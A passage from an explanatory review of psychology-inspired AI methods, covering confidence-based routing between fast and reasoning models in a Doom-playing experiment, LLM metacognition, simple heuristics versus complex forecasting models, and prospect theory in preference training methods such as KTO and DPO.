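| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.16 | 0.89 | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.28 | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.21 | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |

The two most accurate models had the least informative confidence, and using confidence to choose which decisions to pass on was no better than choosing at random. A fifth model, Clef-Flash, was among the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.68. An engineer who picked the fast model by accuracy or calibration would have picked the wrong one.

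The table's best row overstates the gain, because Bailo chose the model and the 30 percent share on the same questions he used to measure it. To correct for this, he chose them on half the games and measured the gain on the other half, repeating the process 500 times. The gain over random choice was then 13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 18. It fell to 8 points when the answer options were in random order. The pair did not clearly beat the reasoning model alone in either case, so the benefit was similar accuracy with far fewer calls to the expensive model.

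The base version of Laya was also sensitive, but only crudely. It was right on 98 percent of the questions where the rules said to fight and on none where they said to leave, and its confidence was high in the first kind of situation and low in the second. Within a single kind of situation, its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.52). Confidence could therefore identify the kinds of situation the model handled badly but not its individual mistakes, which was enough here because its accuracy varied so much between kinds.

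#### Live play

Qwen3.6 wrote about 1,300 tokens per decision, so it was too slow to make 30 percent of the decisions in a game that needs two per second. For live play, Bailo instead had the program call Qwen3.6 when the fast model's confidence stayed low for three decisions in a row, or when the player was stuck, blocked, repeating a command or finding nothing new. The game continued while Qwen3.6 worked, and its chosen command then replaced the fast model's.

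He played 33 games on one map, three with each set-up, and none reached the exit. These are averages per game for four set-ups with the typed-decisions version of Laya:

| | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning model, plans lasting about a second | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning model, game hints and longer plans | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
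| No reasoning: a fixed "explore" command at the same triggers | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The last row is a control in which the player was told to explore whenever a trigger fired. The player covered as much ground this way as when it consulted the reasoning model, so the gain in exploration came from committing to a plan, not from the reasoning behind it. Reasoning may have helped the player survive, but three games per set-up are too few to be sure. The base version of Laya, the best model on the 900 questions, stood still throughout every game it played alone. The test could not reveal this weakness because its scoring rules never counted exploring as the right answer.

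The written reasoning shows why the plans failed. Bailo had added a hint that some doors need keys, but the text describing the game did not report whether a door was locked. In the three main set-ups, all 25 failed plans ended at a closed door. Qwen3.6 concluded in 17 of those cases that it lacked a key, and it chose to open the door only once. Its plans also relied on information about the game that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old. The program had correctly detected that the player was in trouble, but more thinking could not supply the missing information about the doors.

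### Can a model learn what it knows?

Training might make a model's confidence more reliable. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small language models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics than the training ones. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

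The researchers then asked what the models had learned to track. One candidate was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the right option. The other was consistency, or how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the answer probabilities / log of the number of options)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. A model that gives 97 percent to a wrong option and 1 percent to each of three others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. On new medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably gave the same wrong answer.

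Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The test questions closely resembled the training ones, and confidence followed accuracy with a correlation of 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all the datasets, confidence reflected consistency more when questions were further from the training data. The models had learned how accurate they were on familiar topics, but relied on consistency elsewhere.

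Yax and colleagues think it may be unavoidable that a model's confidence follows the consistency of its answers more closely than their accuracy. A model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth, and it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. They point to a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, in which people's confidence about what they had seen showed the same pattern. The models Yax and colleagues tested answered without written reasoning, so the results may differ for models that reason first.

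Another approach is to ask the model about more than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, effort required, ability and how pleasant the task was. The scales come from cognitive appraisal theory, which describes how people evaluate their situations. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort predicted it best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did so on recall tasks. The best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the practical gain, because the researchers chose the best rating for each model from the same results they used to measure the gain.

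### When no outside check exists

Accurate monitoring doesn't guarantee that more thinking will help, because that also depends on the slow solver. In Bailo's experiment, a fast model trained specifically on Doom answered 86 percent of the command questions correctly, and its confidence was a good guide to which answers were right (AUROC 0.86). Passing the 30 percent of questions on which it was least confident to Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, lowered overall accuracy to 84 percent because Qwen3.6 did worse on those questions than the fast model had.

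An engineer can measure this on questions with known answers and set the threshold from the results. Both training methods for adaptive reasoning also relied on known answers, and the papers describing them do not show that the savings in computation carry over to open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or planning a project. There the machine has to estimate the value of further thought from signals such as how consistent its answers are. Those signals are least reliable when the machine is consistently wrong about something unfamiliar, which is also when it most needs to keep thinking. It would then stop early, and reasoning for longer might not correct the mistake, because the same false belief could enter every attempt.

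## When do simple rules of thumb beat complex models?

In SOFAI and similar systems, a quick answer saves time, and a slower method can correct it. Gigerenzer, who has long disputed Kahneman's emphasis on errors, thinks a simple rule can be more accurate even when time and computing power are plentiful. If he is right, engineers have a reason to copy human heuristics even though machines do not share human limits.

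In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) argues that algorithms based on theories of how people think should concentrate on problems that are poorly defined or change unexpectedly, because human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. His stable-world principle is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He applies this to chess. Simon, who had a similar aim, studied how chess masters think, and in 1958 he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did so only in 1997, mainly through speed of calculation.

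Gigerenzer gives the example of a parent deciding whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. The count is now 2 against 12, which still favours the river, but a sensible parent will suspect that the river has changed and the old record no longer applies. In a stable world, ignoring the record would be a mistake. Gigerenzer calls a strategy ecologically rational when it suits the environment where someone uses it.

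### Three kinds of rule

Two of the best-known rules choose between a pair of options by comparing them on several cues, or pieces of evidence. Tallying counts the cues that favour each option and picks the one with more. Take-the-best looks at the cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first one that favours either option. It ranks the cues by validity:

validity = right predictions / (right predictions + wrong predictions)

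If a cue favoured one team in 50 past matches and that team won 40 of them, its validity is 0.8. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, illustrate the rules with a football match between Germany and England. These are invented figures for such a match:

| Cue | Validity | Team it favours |
|---|---|---|
| League position | 0.80 | neither |
| Result of their last match | 0.70 | Germany |
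| Playing at home | 0.65 | England |
| Recent goals | 0.60 | England |

The teams are level in league position, so take-the-best skips that cue and picks Germany based on the last result. Tallying picks England because two cues favor England and one favors Germany.

The third kind of rule, a fast-and-frugal tree, sorts cases into categories by asking a few questions in order, with a possible decision after each one. In a talk also called *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer presents a tree for spotting vulnerable banks, which he developed with economists at the Bank of England:

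| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the leverage ratio (core capital / total assets) below 4.1%? | red flag | go to 2 |
| 2. Is the market-based capital ratio (stock-market value / risk-weighted assets) below 16.8%? | red flag | go to 3 |
| 3. Is the loan-to-deposit ratio (retail loans / retail deposits) above 1.4? | red flag | green flag |

Suppose a bank has core capital of $50 billion and total assets of $1,000 billion. Its leverage ratio is 5 percent, so it passes the first question. Its stock-market value is $60 billion and its risk-weighted assets are $400 billion, a ratio of 15 percent, so it gets a red flag. The tree stops there, so even an excellent loan-to-deposit ratio would not have changed the result. If the market value were $80 billion, the second ratio would be 20 percent, and the tree would move on to the loan-to-deposit ratio. With retail loans of $300 billion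 and deposits of $250 billion, that ratio would be 1.2, and the bank would get a green flag.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, found that trees of this kind could predict bank failure about as well as standard regression methods, which use more information. Simple single indicators often did better than more complex ones at predicting which banks failed in the global financial crisis. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Gigerenzer worked, summarises the project as showing that heuristics can predict bank failure better than standard complex models. That fits the result for single indicators, but the tree only did about as well as regression. The tree's advantage is that a regulator can explain in a sentence why it flagged a bank. All of this evidence on bank failures comes from one crisis.

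### Flu and lost customers

The best-known case for psychological AI concerns Google Flu Trends, a system that used web searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were related to flu. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically published official figures after a delay of one to two weeks, according to *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*. Google's engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained their model on data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on the following year, its estimates correlated at 0.97 with the official figures.

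Then swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, and the model underestimated flu for months. The engineers expanded it to about 160 variables. Between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google revised it twice more and closed it in 2015.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google's estimates of the share of visits that were flu-related with a simple rule. The rule uses a single number, the most recent week's share, as its prediction for this week. It comes from the old psychological observation that recent experiences come to mind most easily. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, or 9 percent relative to the true figure. Google's was 0.38 points, or 20 percent.

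The comparison favoured the rule in two ways. First, the CDC revises its figures after publishing them, and the main comparison used the final versions, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. For the weeks that have first releases, using those instead gave average errors of 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. Second, the CDC published each week's figure on the Friday of the following week, so until then the rule would have had to rely on a number two weeks old. Google updated its estimate daily, but the comparison used only its final estimate for each week.

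The third case is the hiatus heuristic, which treats customers as lost if they have not bought anything for a certain time. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told Wübben and von Wangenheim (2008) that they used nine months. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that the two researchers tested the rule against a statistical model that assumes customers buy at random, each at their own rate, until they drop out. They fitted the model to the first half of the data, which covered at least 2,330 customers per firm over at least a year and a half.

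| Customers misclassified | Nine-month rule | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 23% | 27% |
| Clothing company | 17% | 25% |

At a third firm, an online CD retailer, the two methods made the same number of errors. The rule seems to use much less information than the model, but the nine-month figure came from managers who had probably watched customers come and go for years. Part of the rule's success may come from that experience, which was not available to the model.

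### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians divide a model's expected error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a model were trained many times on different samples of data, its bias would be the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance would measure how much its predictions changed from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

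Suppose the true value is 10 and the noise is 1. A rigid rule always predicts 8. A flexible model's predictions average 10, but with a small sample it predicts 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Four times as much data would typically cut the variance of those predictions to a quarter.

| | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Flexible model, small sample | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
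| Flexible model, four times the data | 0 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |

Parpart and colleagues used ten cues, such as living space and number of bedrooms, to predict which of two houses had sold for more. Take-the-best, a rigid rule of thumb, beat linear regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses, but regression won when they learned from 100. The rule's rigidity protects it from learning false patterns in a small sample, but also prevents it from learning the true patterns that a larger sample reveals.

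A rule may also lose no accuracy by ignoring information. Suppose the best possible formula gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to only 7, so they can never outweigh the first, and the third and fourth can never outweigh the second. Take-the-best will then always make the same choice as the formula. Gigerenzer cites research finding that conditions like this are common in the data sets that machine learning researchers use. Tallying, by contrast, suits cues that are about equally important.

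If simple rules win because data are scarce, they should lose their advantage as data accumulate, but if they win because one cue dominates, they may keep it. *Prediction with Smart Data*, a University of Lausanne seminar abstract on the hiatus heuristic, supports the second explanation. Across 60 data sets from business, sport, medicine and other areas, the heuristic beat complex algorithms in many cases, mainly because the time since the last event was a dominant cue. Adding variables did not improve the algorithms.

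### Sudden shifts and steady growth

Neither explanation fully accounts for the flu result, because the flu rule's main advantage was how quickly its forecasts recovered from surprises. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Castle, 2021), a reply to the flu study, analyses this advantage. Forecasters call the rule the random walk forecast. It is a poor choice in a stable period, because its error includes the random variation in last week's figure as well as this week's.

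Suppose the random variation in a weekly figure has a variance of 1. A forecaster who always predicts the known long-run average has an expected squared error of 1, and one who repeats last week's figure has an error of 2. If the average then suddenly rises by 3, the first forecaster's error becomes 3² + 1 = 10 and stays there until someone notices the change. The second forecaster's error is 11 in the week of the shift and 2 in every week after it. Repeating the last figure is therefore slightly less accurate in ordinary weeks but much more accurate once a shift has happened.

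The insurance does not cover steady growth. If cases double every week, the rule predicts half the true number each time, which is why Castle warned against using it while an epidemic grows exponentially. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a version that adds the latest change:

prediction = last figure + a × (last figure − the one before)

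Setting a to 0 gives the original rule, and setting it to 1 assumes that the latest change will repeat. If cases go from 2 to 4 to 8, the original rule predicts 4 for the third figure and the version with a = 1 predicts 6. On the flu data, the added term made little difference. Measured in percentage points, the average error was slightly smaller with a = 1 and with a = 0.44, a value fitted to earlier years, than with the original rule. Measured as a percentage of the true figure, the original rule's error was smaller than the error with a = 1 and within one percentage point of the error with a = 0.44.

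Castle concluded that the important property is adaptability, not simplicity. A model that always predicts the same number is as simple as possible, but it fails whenever the level of the data changes. Complex models can be designed to adapt. Her example is the winner of the M4 forecasting competition, a highly complex model that combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent figures than to old ones.

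Castle also argued that models built from huge numbers of variables need not overfit, or learn accidental patterns in their training data. A forecaster who tests 10,000 irrelevant variables with a strict enough threshold will keep only about one. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that Google had cut 50 million search terms to 45 and still failed. Strict selection removes accidental patterns, but the link between flu and winter was real and stopped holding in 2009.

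### Were the cases fair tests?

Gigerenzer describes his cases as an "existence proof", meaning they show that simple rules can win. They are weaker evidence of how often simple rules win, because advocates of such rules chose most of the cases. In *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, Katsikopoulos and Canellas praise a tallying rule for American presidential elections devised by the historian Allan Lichtman. It has 13 true-or-false statements, such as "the economy is not in recession", and predicts that the party in power will lose if six or more are false. They say it was right in every election since 1984, including Donald Trump's victory in 2016. But they note that the rule is supposed to predict the popular vote, which Trump lost that year. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost.

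Google Flu Trends was also easy to beat. A linear regression with two fitted numbers, using the same single figure as the flu rule, did as well as the rule on the final data and had a slightly smaller average error on the first releases. The statisticians Ben Taieb and Taylor objected in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting* that the study covered a single series and left out the standard models of how epidemics spread. They also noted that averages of several flu models had proved more accurate than the individual models, and that the rule gives no measure of how uncertain its forecasts are, which decision makers need.

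Katsikopoulos and colleagues accepted the last point as a challenge for future research. On the others, they could point out that the rule had smaller errors than Google's system in most weeks in each of the ten American surveillance regions. They also argued that their test was harder than the usual one in machine learning, in which researchers randomly split a dataset into training and test cases. Predicting the future exposes a model to events absent from its training data, such as swine flu.

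Gigerenzer describes two later studies that used the flu rule only as a benchmark. They are better evidence, since the researchers had no stake in the rule's success. Aiken and colleagues (2021) tested a neural network, two regression models and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. None beat the rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but the neural network did best three or four weeks ahead. The other study covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual pattern of flu. Exponential smoothing did best, and none of the more complex models consistently beat the rule.

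The winner in that second study is closely related to the flu rule. Simple exponential smoothing predicts

α × last figure + (1 − α) × previous prediction

When α is 1, this is the flu rule, which uses only the latest figure. As α decreases, the forecast gives more weight to older figures, which averages out some of the random variation.

The rule's psychological origin also matters less than its name suggests. Forecasters had long used the rule as a baseline, and since the 1910s marketers have relied on how recently a customer last bought something. An engineer could have found both rules without any theory of the mind.

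### A middle way

Parpart and colleagues found a similar gradual scale between heuristics and regression. It starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights of the cues to minimise

sum of squared prediction errors + θ × sum of squared weights

When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, so chance patterns in a small sample affect them less. Statisticians call this regularisation. It is equivalent to a Bayesian prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and a larger θ means a stronger belief.

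Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each cue is known, so that a higher league position, for example, never counts against a team. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve starting at zero, with width η. As η shrinks, the data have less influence, and each weight approaches the average of its prior, η × √(2/π), or about 0.8η. The weights become tiny but equal, so the model chooses the option with more cues in its favour, as tallying does. A second model suppresses only the information about how the cues overlap. At its extreme, it can reproduce either tallying or take-the-best, depending on how it turns its weights into a choice.

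Parpart and colleagues tested the first model on 20 data sets from an earlier contest between heuristics and regression, training it on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. A prior of medium strength gave the best predictions for every data set and sample size. The second model also did best at medium strength on all 20 data sets. Tallying predicted less accurately than even the regression model at the other end of the scale, because both methods knew the cue directions in advance. In the earlier contests, regression had to learn the directions from small samples and sometimes got them wrong. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics do well because they act like strong and roughly correct prior beliefs, and that giving information less weight is better than discarding it.

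This is the most serious objection to the idea that less information is better, but it has two limits. First, Parpart and colleagues measured accuracy on the test cases for each strength of prior. This shows that a better setting exists, but a forecaster with ten examples would have to find it without seeing the test cases. Second, they split each data set at random, so the training and test cases came from the same stable world, while Gigerenzer's claim is about worlds that change. He reports one test closer to that situation, in which models learned to predict cancer survival in one population and then made predictions for another. Equal weights, the simpler method, did as well as ridge regression and a similar method called lasso.

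Simple rules and complex models often perform about equally well when they are compared across many tasks. Katsikopoulos and Canellas report a study of 64 classification tasks, which ranged from 95 to 32,561 cases with a median of 904. Two simple rules, fast-and-frugal trees and tallying, each had an average error rate of 20.9 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for CART, a standard method for building decision trees from data. CART tended to be more accurate on easy tasks, and the simple rules on hard ones.

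A simple rule can also keep up when data are plentiful, if the outcome is hard to predict. Gigerenzer describes a study by Jung and colleagues (2020) of 165,000 criminal cases, in which the task was to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Their program selected a few features, fitted a regression and rounded its weights to whole numbers. The resulting rule uses only age and earlier failures to appear:

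| Age | Points | Earlier failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | none | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | one | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

A 25-year-old with one earlier failure scores 4, which is above the threshold of 3.5, so the rule advises against release without bail. The rule matched machine learning models that used all 64 available features, and it outperformed the judges. Although it is as simple as a human heuristic, a statistical program derived it from a large data set.

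On this evidence, simple rules are most useful when there are only a few dozen examples, when one cue dominates, or when the level of the quantity being forecast shifts suddenly and the forecast covers the next week or two. They do worse when data are plentiful and the outcome is fairly predictable, or when change follows a pattern that a model can learn.

The flu tests end in May 2022 and mostly involve small models trained on flu figures alone. Ben Taieb and Taylor proposed a stronger alternative, a single model trained on many time series at once. Such a model could use outbreaks in some regions to learn how an outbreak elsewhere is likely to develop, so it would not have to assume that a region's future resembles its own past. Top entries in the M4 competition used this approach. Ben Taieb and Taylor also pointed out that very large networks can fit their training data exactly and still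 predict new data well, which the traditional trade-off between bias and variance does not explain. Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that researchers should test models trained on many series against simple rules in rapidly changing situations.

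## Can a theory of human preference serve as a training objective?

Unlike heuristics, which are ways of reaching an answer, prospect theory describes how much people like or dislike outcomes, so engineers can use it to define a machine's objective. They have used it to train language models on human feedback and to give learning agents human attitudes to risk.

### The formulas

In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave the theory the mathematical form that AI researchers borrow. Its value function converts a gain or loss of x dollars, measured from the reference point, into a subjective value:

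v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. When λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains, which is loss aversion. A second function replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman fitted these formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure amounts of money. The median estimates were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, people treat a 5 percent chance of a gain as if it were 13 percent, and a 95 percent chance as if it were 79 percent. The table shows the sure amount that the median student considered equal in value to each of four gambles.

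| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | gain of $14 | gain of $78 |
| Losing $100 | loss of $8 | loss of $84 |

The average outcomes are $5 and $95, so the students overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones. They would also pay more than the average loss to avoid an unlikely loss, but would gamble when a loss was nearly certain.

In the coin toss that many people refuse, with $110 to win and $100 to lose, the gain has a value of 110^0.88 = 62.6 and the loss a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. The decision weights for a probability of 0.5 are 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the toss is worth

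0.421 × 62.6 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −32.4

The formulas imply that people would need a prize of about $274 to accept. The median student asked for $202, so the median parameters do not exactly reproduce the median student's answer.

Later estimates of loss aversion vary widely. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites three meta-analyses, which put λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The lowest comes from a re-analysis of the data behind the highest, restricted to lotteries with gains and losses of equal size. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) note in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that many studies assume parameter values from earlier work, and an engineer who assumes λ = 2.25 in this way is relying on an estimate from 25 students.

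### Training on single answers

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements. Most methods need comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A popular example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It keeps a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer y:

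r(y) = log (probability of y under the model in training / probability of y under the reference model)

DPO then minimises

−log σ(β × r(better answer) − β × r(worse answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Comparisons are expensive to collect. Users of a chat service more often click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, with nothing to compare it to. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from such single labels. Its loss is the average of

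λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (r − z₀))) for an answer marked good

λ_U × (1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r))) for an answer marked bad

| Term | Meaning in KTO | Counterpart in prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| r | how much more likely the answer has become | the outcome in dollars |
| z₀ | the average of r over the answers the model would give | the reference point |
| σ | a curve that flattens in both directions | diminishing sensitivity |
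| β | how quickly the curve flattens | α |
| λ_D, λ_U | the weights on good and bad answers | λ |

Suppose that β is 0.1, both weights are 1, z₀ is 2 and an answer has an r of 12. The loss is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 if a user marked the answer good and 0.73 if a user marked it bad, in which case training will push the answer's probability down.

Calculating z₀ exactly would require sampling many answers from the model, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

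KTO resembles prospect theory less closely than its name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced prospect theory's power function, which made training numerically unstable, with a sigmoid. They left out probability weighting because people never see all the answers a model might give. The weights on desirable and undesirable answers both default to 1, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, but it also lists equal default weights.

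Unequal weights would not quite be loss aversion either, because they depend on the user's label and not on which side of z₀ the answer falls. An answer labeled good that has become less likely counts as a loss relative to z₀ but still gets the weight for good answers.

### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split each comparison into one good and one bad answer. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. On the Llama models, without an initial round of training on good examples, KTO did better than DPO, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. In a separate test, people preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's reference answers 73 percent of the time after KTO and 62 percent after DPO.

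KTO also worked on imbalanced data. Trained on only 10 percent of the good answers, with a higher weight on each, it did at least as well as DPO trained on complete pairs.

Their most useful experiment changed one part of KTO at a time. The scores below cover school mathematics (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and the average over six benchmarks.

| Training method | Mathematics | Hard reasoning | Average of six |
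|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| KTO with only one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| KTO with DPO's curve (log σ) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |

The mathematics scores all fall on whole or half points, which suggests a test of 200 questions. Differences of three or four points, including the apparent benefit of the reference point, could therefore be due to chance.

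### Is the benefit psychological?

KTO's advantage over DPO in the table could come from its single-answer format or the shape of its curve. KTO with DPO's curve still learned from single answers but scored about the same as DPO, so nearly all the advantage in this experiment came from the curve. The single-answer format helps by letting developers collect far more data.

Loss aversion did not help. The researchers kept the weight on bad answers at 1 and varied the weight on good ones:

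| Weight on good answers | Mathematics | Hard reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A weight of 0.5 makes bad answers count twice as much as good ones, which is close to the 1992 estimate of human loss aversion. It gave the worst reasoning score of the five weights. Across their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when good answers had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, the opposite of loss aversion. They think weighting bad answers more heavily might suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

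The flat ends of KTO's curve do correspond to diminishing sensitivity, but a simpler explanation for why they help is that they limit the effect of mislabelled examples. Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up by mistake on a terrible answer, and training has made that answer so unlikely that β × (r − z₀) is −5. The log σ curve pushes the model towards the answer about 150 times as strongly as KTO's curve, under which the mistake has almost no effect. The same property can prevent KTO from learning from hard examples that are correctly labelled, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. Statisticians have long used flattening curves to limit the influence of outliers, for reasons unrelated to how people feel about gains.

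Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain learning from single labels without any psychology. They treat the task as classification, with r as the score that separates good answers from bad ones. They prove that the usual classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the same data:

−log σ(r_good − r_bad) < −log σ(r_good) − log σ(−r_bad)

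If r is 1 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classification loss is 0.63. Pushing the classification loss towards zero therefore forces the DPO loss down too. The gap between the two losses is smallest when the method first subtracts the midpoint of the good and bad scores from each score. This midpoint serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point but is derived algebraically.

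On one of the two datasets, KTO and plain classification each achieved only about half of DPO's improvement. Classification with the midpoint matched or beat DPO with some models. This conflicts with the KTO ablation, where using DPO's curve removed nearly all the benefit. The two experiments used different reference points, so the curve may matter less when the reference point is well chosen. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) also reports unstable training with KTO and suggests z₀ as the cause.

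More recent comparisons do not show a consistent advantage for KTO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) ranks 11 methods by their average score out of 10 across four models on a conversation test. KTO came tenth with 8.78, and DPO tied for third with 9.05. Most of that gap came from Mistral, on which KTO scored 7.9 and DPO 8.9. On the other three models, they scored within 0.1 of each other.

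In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether training carries over to a new kind of material. In one test, they trained two models to answer safely about cybercrime and then asked them about violence. Without an initial round of training on good examples, one of the models answered safely 76 percent of the time after KTO and 58 percent after DPO. In another test, they used KTO to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. A judge model rated its summaries above human-written ones for 79 percent of Reddit posts but only 41 percent of news articles.

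Relevant data mattered more than the choice of loss. When a stronger model supplied training examples from the news articles themselves, KTO reached 83.0 percent, DPO 78.5 percent, and ordinary training on good examples 83.4 percent.

Later work has kept the single-answer format more than the psychology. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models on code marked desirable or undesirable. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user by treating that user's own writing as good examples and other users' writing as bad ones. Because users share many tastes, the method also subtracts an estimate of the overlap. Neither task naturally provides pairs of answers to the same prompt.

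### From money to text

Tversky and Kahneman studied how students valued money, whereas KTO applies a similar curve to r, the change in a model's probability of giving an answer, which users never see. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify this with the result that, once a model is as good as its training objective allows, r equals the true reward for an answer plus a term that depends only on the prompt. r is therefore a reasonable stand-in for quality at the end of training, but not necessarily before then. They also write that the value of text to people is "almost certainly different" from that of monetary gambles, and leave the right curve to future research. To find it, researchers would have to measure how people's satisfaction changes as answers get better or worse.

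In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom had worked on KTO, added the part of the theory that KTO had left out. To explain why models usually improve more when they train on their own fresh answers than on a fixed dataset, they argued that fresh answers come closer to the distribution that people perceive, which overstates the chance of extreme outcomes. When training on fixed data, their method regularly updates the reference model to a recent version of the model in training and limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48.

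On instruction-following, training on fresh answers had produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those from fixed data. Updating the reference model and limiting ratios closed this gap, and for one training method they did so more than six times as fast as training on fresh answers. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which methods that train on fresh answers already do, and the limit on ratios accounted for the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that the similar limit in PPO, an older algorithm, is a special case of sampling according to distorted probabilities.

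The proof does not show that the limit works because of human perception. Limiting large changes can steady training whatever people perceive, which is why PPO was designed to limit them. The method also worked on mathematics, where a program checks the answers, so no one's perception of probability affects the score. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical reasoning is still expressed in human language, but greater stability is a simpler explanation. They also assumed, without testing it, that people distort the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of winning or losing money.

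### Agents that weigh risks as people do

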